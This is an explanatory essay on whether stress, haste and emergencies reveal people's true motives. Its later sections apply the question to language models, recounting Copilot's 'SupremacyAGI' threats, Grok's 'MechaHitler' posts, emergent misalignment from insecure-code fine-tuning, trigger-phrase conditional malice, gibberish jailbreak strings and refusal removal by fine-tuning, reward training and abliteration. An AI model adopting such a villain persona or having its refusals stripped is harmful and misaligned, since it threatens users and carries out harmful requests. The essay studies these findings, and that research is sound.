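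### Stress without provocation

Rejecting an unfair offer is a poor measure of cruelty, since many people think it is the right thing to do. Experiments on aggression are a better measure, but *Aggression in Women* explains that in these experiments someone usually provokes the participants first, with shocks, loud noise or harsh criticism. A participant who retaliates may be angry at that person rather than generally stressed.

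In *Gender Differences in Emotional and Overt/Covert Aggressive Responses to Stress* (2007), Verona, Reed and colleagues tested whether stress makes people more aggressive toward someone who did not cause it. They had 49 students supervise an "employee", really an actor, who made many mistakes in a memory task. The students had to give a shock after every mistake, but could choose its strength and length. To put half of the students under stress, the researchers had them wear a harness that blasted compressed air at their throats throughout the task.

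Verona and colleagues expected stress to make men more aggressive and women less so, at least in the strength of their shocks. Men gave stronger shocks than women with or without the air blasts. Stressed women gave weaker shocks than unstressed women, but not shorter ones, and the reduction in strength was related to how sad they felt. The researchers regard the strength of a shock as open aggression and its length as a more covert kind, because other people are less likely to notice it. If stress had removed the women's restraint, their open aggression should have increased.

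Each condition had only about 12 students of each sex, so the margin of error on a difference between two of these groups is about 0.8 standard deviations, and the experiment can't show much about men or women in general. Verona and colleagues also cite work in which heat or foul smells made people more hostile toward strangers, and an earlier experiment of their own in which unpleasant emotion increased aggression only in people already prone to such emotions. That earlier experiment is another case of an existing tendency affecting behavior under stress. But if the colleague snaps at his friend after a disastrous presentation, he may just be irritable and have no grudge.

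All of this concerns mild stress that ends within the hour, and people in real danger may behave differently.

### Ten seconds to decide

A deadline is usually less unpleasant than a hostile panel, but it tests the revelation view more directly, because people who have to answer at once have little time to restrain themselves. In 2012 David Rand, Joshua Greene and Martin Nowak reported results from a game in which four players each decided how much money to put into a common fund, which the researchers doubled and divided equally. Every dollar contributed therefore returned only 50 cents to the person who gave it. People who had to decide within ten seconds contributed more than people who had to wait at least ten seconds. Rand and his colleagues concluded that people's first impulse is to cooperate and that reflection makes them greedier, which would mean that haste reveals a generous motive.

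In 2017, 21 laboratories published a preregistered replication of one of these experiments. Across all participants, time pressure made almost no difference; the rushed group contributed about 0.4 percentage points less. But about two thirds of the rushed group had missed the deadline. When the researchers excluded everyone who broke the time rules, as the original analysis had done, the rushed group contributed about 10 percentage points more.

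Excluding people who took too long, as the larger figure does, can create a difference where there is none, even though those people were not really rushed. Suppose that 40 of every 100 people are quick deciders who contribute 70 percent of their money, and the other 60 are slow deciders who contribute 50 percent, whatever the time limit. The rushed group and the group told to wait will then both contribute 58 percent on average. If only the quick deciders meet the deadline and the researchers drop everyone else, the rushed group's average will rise to 70 percent. Nearly everyone in the other group can wait ten seconds, so its average will stay at 58. Time pressure will seem to have raised contributions by 12 points, although it changed no one's decision.

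There is little evidence that haste makes people in general more cooperative, but it may affect people differently, as stress might. Forbes and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Chen and Krajbich in which time pressure exaggerated people's existing tendencies when sharing money. Someone choosing in a hurry may fall back on a usual preference instead of looking closely at the particular offer. An observer would then learn the person's habits from a rushed decision, but could learn them just as well from a few unhurried ones.

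In 2012 Shaul Shalvi and his colleagues had people roll a die in private and paid them more for reporting higher numbers. People with a short deadline reported higher numbers, which suggested that people's first impulse is to lie and that they need time to be honest. Each of the two experiments had only 72 participants. In 2020 another team published two preregistered replications of one of the experiments, with 428 and 297 people, and time pressure did not increase cheating in either.

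A 2019 meta-analysis by Nils Köbis and colleagues combined experiments on time pressure with others that encouraged people to rely on intuition. Intuition led to somewhat more lying when no specific person bore the loss, for example when the money came from a research budget. When a lie would harm a specific person, intuition had no significant effect. Forbes and colleagues cite an experiment by Speer and colleagues in which stress widened existing differences in dishonesty. People who often cheat may therefore cheat more under pressure, but someone who overstates a die roll in a hurry, at a laboratory's expense, won't necessarily lie to a friend.

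## How people behave in real emergencies

The economist Benno Torgler studied shipwrecks because he thought people in such extreme situations "will reveal their true preferences", as he put it in CBS News' *Sink or Swim?* Researchers could not ethically stage the choice passengers face on a sinking ship, where giving up a lifeboat seat may mean dying. If danger leaves people acting only on self-interest, strong passengers should push ahead of weak ones.

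### The Titanic and the Lusitania

Frey, Savage and Torgler (2010) compared the sinkings of the Titanic, which hit an iceberg in 1912, and the Lusitania, which was torpedoed by a German submarine in 1915. About two thirds of the people on each ship died, and both captains ordered that women and children go first. But the Titanic took 2 hours and 40 minutes to sink, while the Lusitania took 18 minutes.

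Kluger explains in the *Time* article *Titanic vs. Lusitania* that the researchers compared other passengers with a reference group of third-class passengers aged 35 or over traveling without children, whom they expected to have the worst chances of survival.

| Survival compared with the reference group | Titanic | Lusitania |
|---|---|---|
| Children under 16 | +31% | −0.7% |
| Men aged 16 to 35 | −6.5% | +7.9% |
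| Women aged 16 to 35 | +48.3% | +10.4% |
| First-class passengers | +43.9% | −11.5% |

The survival gap between young women and young men was about 55 percentage points on the Titanic and 2.5 points on the Lusitania. Frey and his colleagues attributed the difference to how long each ship took to sink. In their account, a surge of adrenaline first makes people flee, and social norms guide them again only after it wears off. The Lusitania sank while its passengers were still fleeing, which favored young and fit people of both sexes. This explanation resembles the revelation view, in which manners cover an underlying self-interest.

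But with only two ships, any other difference between them could be responsible. The Lusitania's passengers were crossing in wartime and knew what had happened to the Titanic. Thomas Kolditz, who taught leadership at the US Military Academy, told CBS News that officers need time to take charge of an evacuation, so the Titanic's slow sinking may have mattered because it gave them that time. The researchers' own timing also weakens their adrenaline explanation. They wrote that the surge lasts only a few minutes, so it should have begun to fade well before the Lusitania went down, unless each new shock set it off again.

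### Eighteen shipwrecks

Elinder and Erixson (2012), in *Gender, social norms, and survival in maritime disasters*, examined 18 disasters between 1852 and 2011, involving more than 15,000 people. In the 16 that nobody had analyzed before, 17.9 percent of women survived, compared with 34.6 percent of men. Children seem to have had the lowest survival rate, though only nine of these ships had figures for them. Crew members were 18.7 percentage points more likely to survive than passengers.

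Women were clearly more likely than men to survive on only two of the 18 ships, the Titanic and the British ship Birkenhead. Women made up just 1.4 percent of the Birkenhead's passengers, so letting them go first barely reduced the men's chances. Men were clearly more likely to survive on 11 ships. Women did no worse, relative to men, on ships that sank quickly than on ships that sank slowly, which counts against the explanation based on sinking time.

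Elinder and Erixson conclude that "every man for himself" best describes how people behave in such disasters. If they are right, people's behavior on the Titanic, which Frey and his colleagues were trying to explain, was an exception and is a poor guide to human nature.

### What survival rates leave out

Survival rates depend on much more than people's motives. Passengers on a listing ship may have to climb tilted stairs through debris, and men are on average stronger than women. Suppose that if nobody helped anyone else, 50 of 100 men and 15 of 100 women would survive a certain wreck. If the men help, 40 men and 25 women survive. Ten more men die because they helped, but men still survive more often than women, so someone who sees only the final figures will think the men were selfish.

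Elinder and Erixson recognize that a small disadvantage for women is ambiguous for this reason, but they treat a large one as evidence that men seldom gave women priority. That is reasonable, though without knowing how many women would have survived with no help, nobody can say how large the disadvantage must be to support this conclusion.

The Lusitania's survival rates look different depending on which wrecks they are compared with. According to figures from the official Wreck Commissioner's Inquiry, 39 percent of both the men and the women among the passengers survived, as did 27 percent of the children. Compared with the Titanic, those figures suggest that men ignored the order to let women go first, but the Lusitania's women did unusually well compared with those on the 16 other wrecks, where women survived about half as often as men.

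Being given priority for a lifeboat could also be fatal. The Lusitania tilted so far that the lifeboats on one side swung inward over the deck. An extract from Diana Preston's history of the sinking in Smithsonian Magazine describes one boat loaded with women and children slamming into the ship's superstructure, and another going under with its passengers because nobody could cut it free. A man who unselfishly gave a woman his place in one of those boats may have shortened her life. The inquiry also found that many of the women and children who died had reached the water and died there of exhaustion.

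Orders and location also affected who survived. Observatory's *Starboard Side*, a chapter of a history of the Titanic, describes evidence that the crew kept men out of the boats on the port side but let them into those on the starboard side after the women. Of two equally selfish men, one could therefore survive and the other die because they stood on different sides of the ship. A man whom an officer turned away had not chosen to give up a seat, and officers reportedly shot at men who disobeyed. Elinder and Erixson found some evidence that an order to put women and children first helps women. In their most complete analysis, it raised women's survival relative to men's by 9.6 percentage points, though only three of the 16 ships had such an order.

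Crew members may have survived at higher rates partly because their job was to row passengers to safety, rather than because they were selfish. The British Wreck Commissioner's Inquiry found that nearly all the Titanic's deck hands had left to man other lifeboats by the time the last ones were being readied. Such duties can't explain the crew's whole advantage, since cooks and stewards were also crew, and 7 of the 16 captains whose fate Elinder and Erixson considered did not go down with their ships.

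Eyewitness accounts describe behavior more directly, but they disagree. In his court opinion on the Lusitania (*Mayer Opinion pages 23-28*), Judge Mayer found no panic and "a marked consideration for women and children". The official inquiry found little panic at first but near-panic later. Both wrote during the war about victims of a German attack, so they had a reason to be generous. Preston, who read hundreds of letters sent to a woman searching for news of her young son, concluded that people "instinctively helped one another", the opposite of the instinct Torgler found on the same ship.

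A passenger named Theodate Pope was struggling in the water when a terrified man without a life jacket landed on her shoulders, apparently believing she could hold him up. She said "Oh, please don't" before going under. When he felt her sink, he let go. An observer who looked away before he let go would have remembered him as a man who drowned a woman to save himself.

### How strangers become a group

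Research on fires, bombings and earthquakes shows more clearly what people do for one another, because researchers can ask the survivors. *Facilitating Collective Psychosocial Resilience in the Public in Emergencies* (2019), by the psychologist John Drury and his colleagues, reviews evidence that survivors commonly help each other before professional rescuers can. Drury's team attributes this help to *shared identity*, the sense of belonging to the same group.

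*Are we in this together?* (2023), a paper on using drones in emergencies, describes how a shared threat leads strangers to help each other. People on a train are at first a crowd only in the physical sense, each with their own destination. When the carriage fills with smoke, they all face the same threat and start to think of themselves as "us". This new identity overrides the ones that separated them, such as commuter and tourist. Another passenger's injury then becomes the group's problem, and people can expect help from strangers as well as give it.

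Drury and his colleagues cite interviews with 21 survivors of emergencies, in which those who had felt united with the crowd described more mutual help. Such interviews can miss harmful behavior, because people who trampled someone are unlikely to admit it and the victim may have died. The review also cites a survey of 1,240 people after an earthquake in Chile, which linked shared identity to giving support. This sample is much larger, but helping could have led to the shared identity, since people who dig out their neighbors may well feel closer to them afterward.

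The review considers two other explanations. One is that existing relationships give people reasons to stay together, even at some risk. In the shipwrecks, people who traveled in groups were less likely to survive than people who traveled alone, which fits this explanation. Passengers who cared only for themselves would have had no reason to wait for a slow companion. On the Lusitania, Mary Hammond refused to board a lifeboat without her husband. There was room for both, but the crew lost control of the ropes, everyone fell out, and he never saw her again.

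Social norms are the other explanation. In a fatal crush at a concert by The Who, men tried to help women more often than women tried to help men, and in a fire at the Beverly Hills Supper Club, people helped the old and infirm more than they helped the able-bodied. This looks like the script view applied to good behavior, with people helping those they have learned they are supposed to help in a disaster.

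Existing ties, a general rule about helping the infirm, and shared identity probably all contribute to people helping each other in emergencies. Existing ties can't explain help between strangers, and a rule about helping the infirm can't explain why only some crowds feel united. Shared identity can explain both, but the evidence for it is the least direct, because researchers have to infer how people felt from their later accounts.

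Like the tend-and-befriend theory of stress, shared identity fits poorly with the view that stress reveals true motives. If smoke on a train creates a feeling of "us" among the passengers, their wish to help these particular strangers did not exist before the emergency.

### Street fights on camera

Video shows how people behaved without relying on their memories. In *Would I be Helped?* (2020), Philpot, Liebst and colleagues studied surveillance footage of 219 public conflicts in Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster, England. In 90.9 percent of the conflicts, at least one bystander tried to calm things down, which the researchers counted as intervening. Examples included gesturing, stepping between the opponents, pulling an aggressor away and comforting a victim.

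Earlier estimates were mostly far lower. Observers in bars had recorded calming interventions in 26 to 40 percent of assaults, and one study of official case files found attempts at mediation in 11 percent. Philpot and colleagues argue that those methods miss a lot in a chaotic fight, which seems right, since police reports rarely mention small gestures such as a hand on someone's shoulder.

The 90.9 percent figure is easy to misread as a fact about individuals. The average conflict had about 16 bystanders and 3.8 interveners, so roughly three quarters of the people watching did nothing that the coders counted as help. If each of 16 bystanders independently had only a 14 percent chance of stepping in, the chance that at least one would do so is

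1 − (1 − 0.14)¹⁶ ≈ 0.91

A victim can therefore be fairly confident that somebody in a crowd will help, even if most people don't. In the footage, each additional bystander raised the odds that someone intervened by about 10 percent. This is compatible with the *bystander effect*, in which each person is less likely to help when others are present, since a larger crowd also contains more potential helpers.

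The footage is strong evidence against the belief that city crowds usually abandon victims, but weaker evidence about how people behave in mortal danger. The camera operators recorded everything from animated disagreements to serious violence, so some of the bystanders risked little. The researchers also did not count aggressive interventions, so their result doesn't show how many bystanders joined the fight. But the recordings had no sound, so the researchers missed anyone who helped by shouting that the police were coming.

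Philpot and colleagues found no significant difference between the three cities in how often bystanders intervened, although the public feels much less safe in Cape Town's center than in the other two, and fear might be expected to keep people there at a distance. The data were about 17 times as likely if location made no difference as if it did, though the separate estimates for each city are imprecise.

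### Danger compared with drink and fatigue

Nobody has followed the same people through intoxication, sleep loss and an emergency such as a fire, as the convergence test requires. For now, researchers can compare only different groups of people, and that comparison gives little support to the view that these states reveal true motives.

Drinkers became more aggressive when provoked and more careful when a warning was prominent. Sleepless people were less willing to help a stranger with grocery bags, yet people often help strangers in emergencies, where helping can be far more dangerous. Everyone may have the same underlying kindness, with tired people lacking the energy to act on it and frightened people having plenty. If so, fatigue and danger do much more than remove restraint, and an observer has to allow for these other effects before inferring a person's motives from behavior in either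 state.

The narrowing view explains this behavior somewhat better. An injured person in plain sight is hard to ignore, and so is a lifeboat about to leave, so narrowed attention could produce both rescues and stampedes. But it is too easy to decide afterward which of the two was more prominent. The footage also can't separate the effects of alcohol from those of danger, because the cameras covered districts full of bars and some bystanders had probably been drinking.

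It is also uncertain whether danger weakens self-control at all, and none of these studies measured it during an emergency. Charles Lauriat, a Boston bookseller, left a doomed lifeboat on the Lusitania after failing to persuade its occupants to jump, then got a collapsible boat into working order with a penknife and rowed around picking people up. He seems to have been thinking clearly, and if so, he chose to help others the way he would make any ordinary decision.

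### Whether helping is the deeper motive

Believers in the revelation view can accept the evidence of mutual help and conclude that kindness, not selfishness, is the deeper motive. They can argue that shyness and etiquette keep people from approaching strangers in daily life, and that danger removes those barriers. Anthony Mawson, a professor at the University of Mississippi Medical Center, made a similar point to CBS News when he said that people who face a threat together can drop their formal roles and act like brothers.

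This is the most attractive version of the view, and it may be right about some people. But Mawson thought a slow sinking would produce more attachments because they grow during the danger, so they can't have been already present but hidden when the passengers boarded.

The reply also makes the revelation view very hard to refute. If pushing past a child in a fire reveals selfishness and turning back for her reveals kindness, no behavior could count against the claim that fire reveals character. Torgler's comparison has the same problem, since either the rush for the Lusitania's boats or the order on the Titanic could be taken to show people's true preferences.

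Researchers could test the claim by checking whether people's helpfulness before a disaster, such as years of volunteering, predicts who helps during the disaster better than it predicts who helps on an ordinary day. The shared-identity account predicts instead that help will depend on whether people have come to see one another as part of the same group, whatever their earlier records.

Suppose the office catches fire and the polite colleague who once insulted his friend goes back inside to rescue that friend. The rescue may be weak evidence of how he feels about the friend, because most people might have done the same, even if the friend feels that he has finally seen the real man. If 20 of 100 colleagues have a grudge against the friend, and 16 of those 20 would go back for him, along with 72 of the other 80, then a rescue lowers the probability of a grudge only from 20 to 18 percent.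 Staying outside would raise it to 33 percent, although some of the people who stay outside will have frozen or not known that the friend was still in the building.

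## Three readings of a language model that behaves out of character

In February 2024 a Reddit user found a prompt that made Microsoft's chatbot Copilot act like a tyrant. In it, the user complained about the chatbot's new name, SupremacyAGI, and a legal duty to worship it, and asked to call it Copilot instead. Understanding AI's *The many masks LLMs wear* describes replies in which the chatbot insisted on the new name, threatened one person with torture and death, and ordered them to kneel. Microsoft blocked the prompt within days.

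People explain such episodes much as they explain a drunken insult. On the *mask account*, post-training had hidden a drive to dominate, and the question revealed it. On the *impairment account*, the strange question disrupted whatever normally makes the model apply its rules, and the threats served no aim. On the *persona account*, the question led the model to continue the conversation as a different character, the power-mad computer of science fiction.

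### The monster behind the smile

The emblem of the mask account is the shoggoth, a shapeless monster in H. P. Lovecraft's *At the Mountains of Madness*. The shoggoths' makers bred them as servants, but the creatures developed minds of their own and rebelled. Lambert's *What's With the Shoggoths?* traces the image to December 2022, a month after ChatGPT's launch, when a Twitter user called TetraspaceWest drew two of them. One represented GPT-3 just after pretraining, and the other, holding up a tiny smiley-face mask, represented the same model after post-training.

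People who use the image disagree about what is behind the mask. Willison (2025) quotes Colin Fraser's version, in which Anthropic's Claude is a fictional character and the shoggoth writes its lines. Fraser doubts that the shoggoth's motivations count as motivations, and thinks it only produces text likely to please the people who rate it. Berg and Rosenblatt (2025), in *The Monster Inside ChatGPT*, describe something closer to human malice. They spent 20 minutes and $10 *fine-tuning* OpenAI's GPT-4o (training the finished model further on a small set of examples) with computer code that had security flaws. They then asked it more than 10,000 neutral questions about the future it would like for various groups. The original model gave friendly answers, but the altered one sometimes called for the extermination of ethnic groups or wished for a Congress under its control. Berg and Rosenblatt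 conclude that post-training is face paint over the darkness a model absorbs from its training text.

The best support for the mask account is how easily people can remove a model's refusals. In *Who's asking?* (2024), Ghandeharioun, Yuan and colleagues also reported that harmful content could persist inside a chat model of that time even when its reply was safe. They concluded that safety training had added local safeguards without removing the underlying abilities.

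Both findings are about what a model can produce, while the mask account is about what it is driven to do. A pharmacist can know the lethal dose of every drug on the shelf, and refuse to tell a customer, without secretly wanting to poison anyone.

Berg and Rosenblatt's own results are also hard to explain by a single hidden drive, since the altered model's answers about white people ranged from hatred of them to white supremacy. They point out that the hostility was systematic, with Jews targeted nearly five times as often as black people. But a model that had merely learned to imitate hateful writing on the internet would show the same pattern, because that writing also targets some groups more than others.

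The Assistant can also disappear altogether. Marks and colleagues describe how, when someone asks a chatbot to repeat a word such as "company" many times, the output can eventually degenerate into text resembling pretraining data. When they asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a poem about cats without the usual dialogue formatting, it produced settings from a programmer's notebook file. If the Assistant were a mask hiding a monster, we might expect the monster to appear in these cases. Defenders of this account could reply that a cunning monster might stay hidden even then, but they would then have to give up the evidence that made the account attractive.

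In March 2023 a post on the forum LessWrong, *Why do we assume there is a real shoggoth behind the LLM?*, asked what evidence there was for a separate intelligence, the "shoggoth", behind the characters a language model plays. One reader answered that there were only characters, at every level. Another, Gwern, objected that characters don't compute, so something beneath them has to produce them. Gwern is right, but whatever produces the characters need not have aims of its own, since a film projector also produces characters without having aims.

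### Errors without an aim

The clearest cases for the impairment account involve near-gibberish strings, found by automated search, that make some models comply with harmful requests. It's hard to see why any character, good or evil, would be more obliging to someone who typed one. Marks and colleagues think the strings exploit bugs in the network, which still portrays the Assistant, but badly. They compare this to changing a character's behavior by getting the story's author drunk.

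Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how far models' failures are consistent. They gave models the same task at least 30 times and split the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Suppose a model should pay a supplier $100. If it pays $130 every time, its bias is 30, its variance is zero and its mean squared error is 900. If it pays $70 half the time and $130 the other half, its bias is zero because the average payment is correct, but its variance is 900, so its mean squared error is also 900. The model consistently favors the supplier only in the first case.

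On science questions, coding tasks and safety questionnaires, answers became less consistent as models reasoned longer or took more actions. Even when models attempted the same question repeatedly, the errors in their longer attempts were more scattered, though these attempts were about as accurate as the shorter ones. Hägele and colleagues therefore expect future failures to resemble industrial accidents more than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

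The tests used models from 2025 on ordinary tasks, so the result is weak evidence about jailbreaks or threats. Consistency is also an imperfect sign of an aim. A model that always answers that 9.11 is larger than 9.9 is consistent but presumably has no agenda, and a model with an agenda might act on it only in some attempts. Still, the measure exposes a weakness in the impairment account of SupremacyAGI. A disrupted process should produce incoherent output, but Copilot wrote fluent prose in the voice of a recognizable villain.

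### A character learned in pretraining

Marks and colleagues call their version of the persona account the *persona selection model*. It has four steps.

1. In pretraining, a model learns to simulate many kinds of people, robots and villains.
2. In post-training, each example of the Assistant's replies is evidence about what sort of character would say such a thing.
3. The replies users get then depend largely on the traits that the model attributes to the Assistant.
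4. The conversation can supply evidence too, and move the model toward another character.

*Where is the Mind?* (2026), a philosophical paper, stresses that on this account post-training gives more weight to the Assistant persona but does not eliminate the others. A question that assumes worship is compulsory fits a story about a machine tyrant, and Copilot continued that story.

The main evidence for the account is *emergent misalignment*, in which training a model to misbehave in one narrow area makes it misbehave broadly. Betley and colleagues discovered this in 2025 by fine-tuning models on 6,000 examples of insecure code. According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026), one model gave misaligned answers, such as praise for dictators, 20 percent of the time on eight selected questions and 6 percent of the time on a preregistered set of 48. Before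 publishing, Betley's team asked AI safety researchers to predict the results, and few if any anticipated them.

When the researchers presented the same code as material for a security course, most of the broad misbehavior disappeared. The persona selection model explains this with Bayes' rule. Suppose a model starts out treating the Assistant as 98 percent likely to be helpful and competent, 1 percent likely to be careless and 1 percent likely to be malicious, and that these characters would insert a security hole into someone's code 0.1, 30 and 50 percent of the time. After one such example, the helpful character's probability falls to 11 percent and the malicious one's rises to 56 percent. But if the user asked for flawed code to use in a class, all three characters would probably supply it, so the example would change nothing. Similarly, an insult is weak evidence of a grudge in an office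 where everyone insults everyone after a few drinks. Marks and colleagues think it goes too far to say that fine-tuning is only this kind of updating.

OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) looked for a misaligned character in GPT-4o's internal activations. After the model was fine-tuned on bad car-maintenance advice, it suggested bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting when asked for quick ways to make money. The researchers separated activations into simpler patterns, called features, using a tool they had trained on the model as it was before post-training. One feature became much more active in the misaligned models. In pretraining text, it responded most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters, including a war criminal and a fictional villain. Adding the feature to the original model's activations caused misaligned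 answers, and subtracting it from the misaligned models' activations reduced them.

Later work supports this. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) steered individual features in four other models and produced misaligned answers up to 62 percent of the time. They searched a million web documents for the origin of these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. Nadaf extracted a set of persona directions from a model before any harmful fine-tuning. Blocking them throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7 percent to zero, while blocking random directions made no difference. Adding them to the original model produced misaligned answers up to 45.4 percent of the time.

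Two results from Nadaf's experiment give the persona account less support. Blocking the directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behavior, which may be the only reason the broad kind didn't appear. In Nadaf's fine-tunes, the security-course framing also did not reduce misaligned answers. Models trained on insecure code gave them 1.8 to 5.2 percent of the time, and those trained on the educational version 4.5 to 8.0 percent. All of this comes from one fairly small model, but the framing's protective effect is central to the persona account and should appear in that model too.

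The malicious character was in the model before the fine-tuning, as the mask account claims, but it was one of many characters the model could portray, including kind ones. OpenAI also found that a model misaligned by training on insecure code gave no misaligned answers after training on just 120 examples of secure code. If friendliness is superficial because it is so easily removed, the malice is superficial for the same reason.

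### What may lie behind the character

Marks and colleagues are unsure whether the Assistant is the only source of aims in the system, and describe a range of possibilities. At one extreme, the network is a shoggoth that portrays the Assistant for its own reasons. At the other, it is like an operating system that runs the Assistant and has no aims of its own. In between, it may contain a simple router that chooses among characters. A model trained to keep users engaged might learn to switch characters until one held the user's attention, even if none of the characters cared about engagement. Another possibility is an actor, a humanlike persona that plays the Assistant and may distort the part.

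One of their experiments counts against the pure operating system view. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message from a user who promises it a probability puzzle if a coin lands heads and a request for help with mass poisoning if it lands tails. The message broke off just before the result, and the model had to continue it in the user's voice. It wrote "heads" 88 percent of the time and "tails" 1 percent. Across 50 variations, including some that swapped the sides of the coin, the model favored whichever result led to the task it preferred as the Assistant. Before post-training, the model typically gave each side about 50 percent.

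The Assistant's preferences can affect text that the Assistant isn't supposed to be writing. Marks and colleagues note that this could happen with a shoggoth that has preferences like the Assistant's, or with an operating system in which the Assistant's traits have leaked into everything else. In both cases the preference is for the harmless task, which would be surprising if the model were hiding malicious motives.

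### Where the human comparisons fail

The mask account is the revelation view applied to a model. The impairment account resembles the narrowing view, since both explain the behavior as a failure to take all the relevant considerations into account. The persona account resembles the conditional view in allowing a model many tendencies that depend on context. *Behavioral Assurance for Socially Deployed AI Agents* (2026) tested several characters built on one model and found that they gave the same core advice but differed in what they added, in patterns that the paper likens to Mischel and Shoda's if-then profiles.

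The persona account also resembles the script view, because models learn from stories how an AI is supposed to go wrong. When Marks and colleagues wrote the start of a private thought in which Claude Opus 4 was concealing its secret goal, the model filled in the goal as making paperclips, a stock example from discussions of AI takeover. They consider it extremely implausible that training gave Claude that goal. The young Teton Sioux man who threw away his hat after his first beers had also learned from others what drunks do. But drinkers may also follow a script because it excuses their behavior, and nothing suggests that a model plays a villain to escape blame.

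None of the accounts has an equivalent of blood alcohol, a single quantity that researchers can raise, measure and wait out. Fine-tuning doesn't wear off, so emergent misalignment is more like the result of a short, bad apprenticeship than like intoxication. The fine-tuning could create a tendency as well as uncover one.

A chatbot in a new conversation also has no memory of what produced its words in the old one, and can at most comment on a transcript. The colleague, by contrast, can apologize the next morning or admit that he meant it, and his friend can compare the explanation with what he knows.

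The comparison is weakest for restraint and impulse. Drink may weaken a person's restraint without weakening the impulse, but in a model both come from the same kind of training, which adjusts one set of weights to make some text more likely. Defenders of the mask account can reply that pretraining came first and that refusals are a late addition. This reply has some support, since researchers have found a few features specific to post-trained models, and some of them concern refusal. But the Assistant's helpfulness also has early roots, since the Assistant Axis already exists in models before post-training, where it seems to represent helpful people.

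### What the four tests would show

The tests for drunken behavior also work for models, with jailbreaks, long conversations and threats as the altered states.

| Test | Mask account | Impairment account | Persona account |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Reversal:** does the behavior flip when the cues flip? | No, the same drive keeps showing | Yes, toward whatever is most prominent, or it becomes erratic | Yes, if the new cues suggest a different character |
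| **Convergence:** do different alterations produce the same behavior? | Yes, in the same model | Rules fail each time, but what follows varies | Only if they suggest the same character |
| **Prediction:** does the behavior forecast ordinary conduct? | Yes, where safeguards are weak | No, beyond a higher rate of errors | Only in contexts that suggest the same character |
| **Competence:** do unrelated skills fail too? | No | Yes | Only if the character lacks them |

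The competence test has the most evidence so far. In *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two fairly small models on replies by an openly evil assistant, and separately on merely incorrect advice. The evil replies made the models far more malicious but left their scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, almost unchanged. The incorrect advice lowered the scores and produced almost no malice. A general impairment can't explain the malice from the evil replies, because it would have lowered the scores too. But this result is less surprising than the one with insecure code, because the evil replies taught malice openly. The finding about incorrect advice conflicts with OpenAI's, perhaps because Su and colleagues used smaller models and counted only clearly harmful or unethical intent.

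Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, found a subtler impairment. They had models answer a questionnaire about moral values as 100 different characters, ten times each. After training on insecure code, GPT-4o chose the most extreme ratings 73 percent of the time, compared with 19 percent before training and 48 percent after training on secure code. Across four families of models, the same character's answers also became less repeatable, though training on secure code caused much of that loss too. None of the models detectably lost general knowledge. Training on insecure code may both change which character a model plays and make it worse at playing characters, so the persona and impairment accounts may each be partly right. The persona selection model doesn't settle this because, as *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*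 (2026) points out, it doesn't predict how coherent the new character will be.

Nadaf found that models fine-tuned separately on bad medical, financial and sports advice had changed in nearly the same internal direction, with a similarity of 0.90, compared with 0.11 expected by chance. The mask and persona accounts both predict this convergence. But this was an easy test, because all three models were trained on bad advice. Comparing the effects of a jailbreak and a long, friendly conversation would be a harder test, because the two have much less in common.

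Su and colleagues trained models to be malicious when a certain phrase appeared and benign otherwise. Without the phrase, the models' malice stayed near its ordinary level. This shows that a model can have a tendency that depends on a cue, but the researchers deliberately trained the models to have that dependence.

A public failure in July 2025 came closer to a natural test of whether a model's behavior in one setting predicts its behavior in another. The Grok bot on the social network X began praising Hitler and calling itself MechaHitler, while the Grok chatbot on its developer xAI's own website did not change in the same way. Understanding AI suggests that the bot on X kept reading users' reactions to its worst posts and took on the persona more fully. If so, its behavior on X was a poor guide to the same model's behavior elsewhere, as the persona account predicts. But xAI blamed a change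 that gave the bot on X new instructions, including one not to fear offending people, so the two versions may have differed in more than their audience.

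## What remains when a model's refusals are removed

Refusals are the easiest part of a chatbot's good behavior to remove, so removing them seems the obvious way to test the mask account. There are several methods, and if they all expose one hidden drive, the same model should behave similarly after each one.

Kabir and Tiganj (2026), in *Behind Harmful Compliance*, compared three ways of making a model comply with harmful requests. They used two fairly small models with downloadable weights, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, in versions that the developers had already trained to refuse such requests. (They call these "base" models, a term that usually means models fresh from pretraining.) They trained one copy of each model to imitate harmful answers. They gave a second copy only harmful requests, let it write its own replies, and rewarded the replies that broke safety rules.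 They edited the weights of a third copy, without training it, to delete an internal pattern associated with refusing, a procedure known as *abliteration*.

A separate model then scored the replies to harmful requests on a scale from 1 (harmless) to 5 (fully harmful). All six altered models scored close to 5. Someone who saw only those replies would think the three methods had done the same thing.

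### Skill and recognition of harm

Tests of other abilities gave very different results.

| | Original | Trained on harmful answers | Trained by reward | Refusal deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Grade-school math, Qwen** | 84% | 75% | 84% | 85% |
| **Grade-school math, Llama** | 77% | 2% | 78% | 77% |
| **Coding, Qwen** | 85% | 71% | 84% | 85% |
| **Coding, Llama** | 68% | 0% | 69% | 67% |

On the competence test, the impairment account fits the Llama model trained on harmful answers, which could no longer do sums or write working code, but not the reward-trained models, which became just as willing to help with harm and kept their skills. The damage may come partly from how long and hard the researchers trained that model. Kabir and Tiganj acknowledge that they did not fully match the two kinds of training, and that stopping the training on harmful answers earlier would have left those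 models noticeably less compliant.

Jailbreaks that change only the prompt also make models somewhat less capable. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that the loss is smaller in stronger models, averaging 33.1 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 7.7 percent for Claude Opus 4.6.

Kabir and Tiganj also checked whether the altered models could still recognize a harmful request. They told each model to rate the request instead of answering it, scoring how clearly it broke safety rules, how strongly a safe assistant should refuse it, and how far it sought usable harmful guidance. The reward-trained models gave about the same ratings as the originals, so they gave high harm ratings to requests they would have carried out if asked directly. The ratings of the models trained on harmful answers fell sharply. Deleting refusal left Llama's ratings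 near the original level and lowered Qwen's, but by less than training on harmful answers did.

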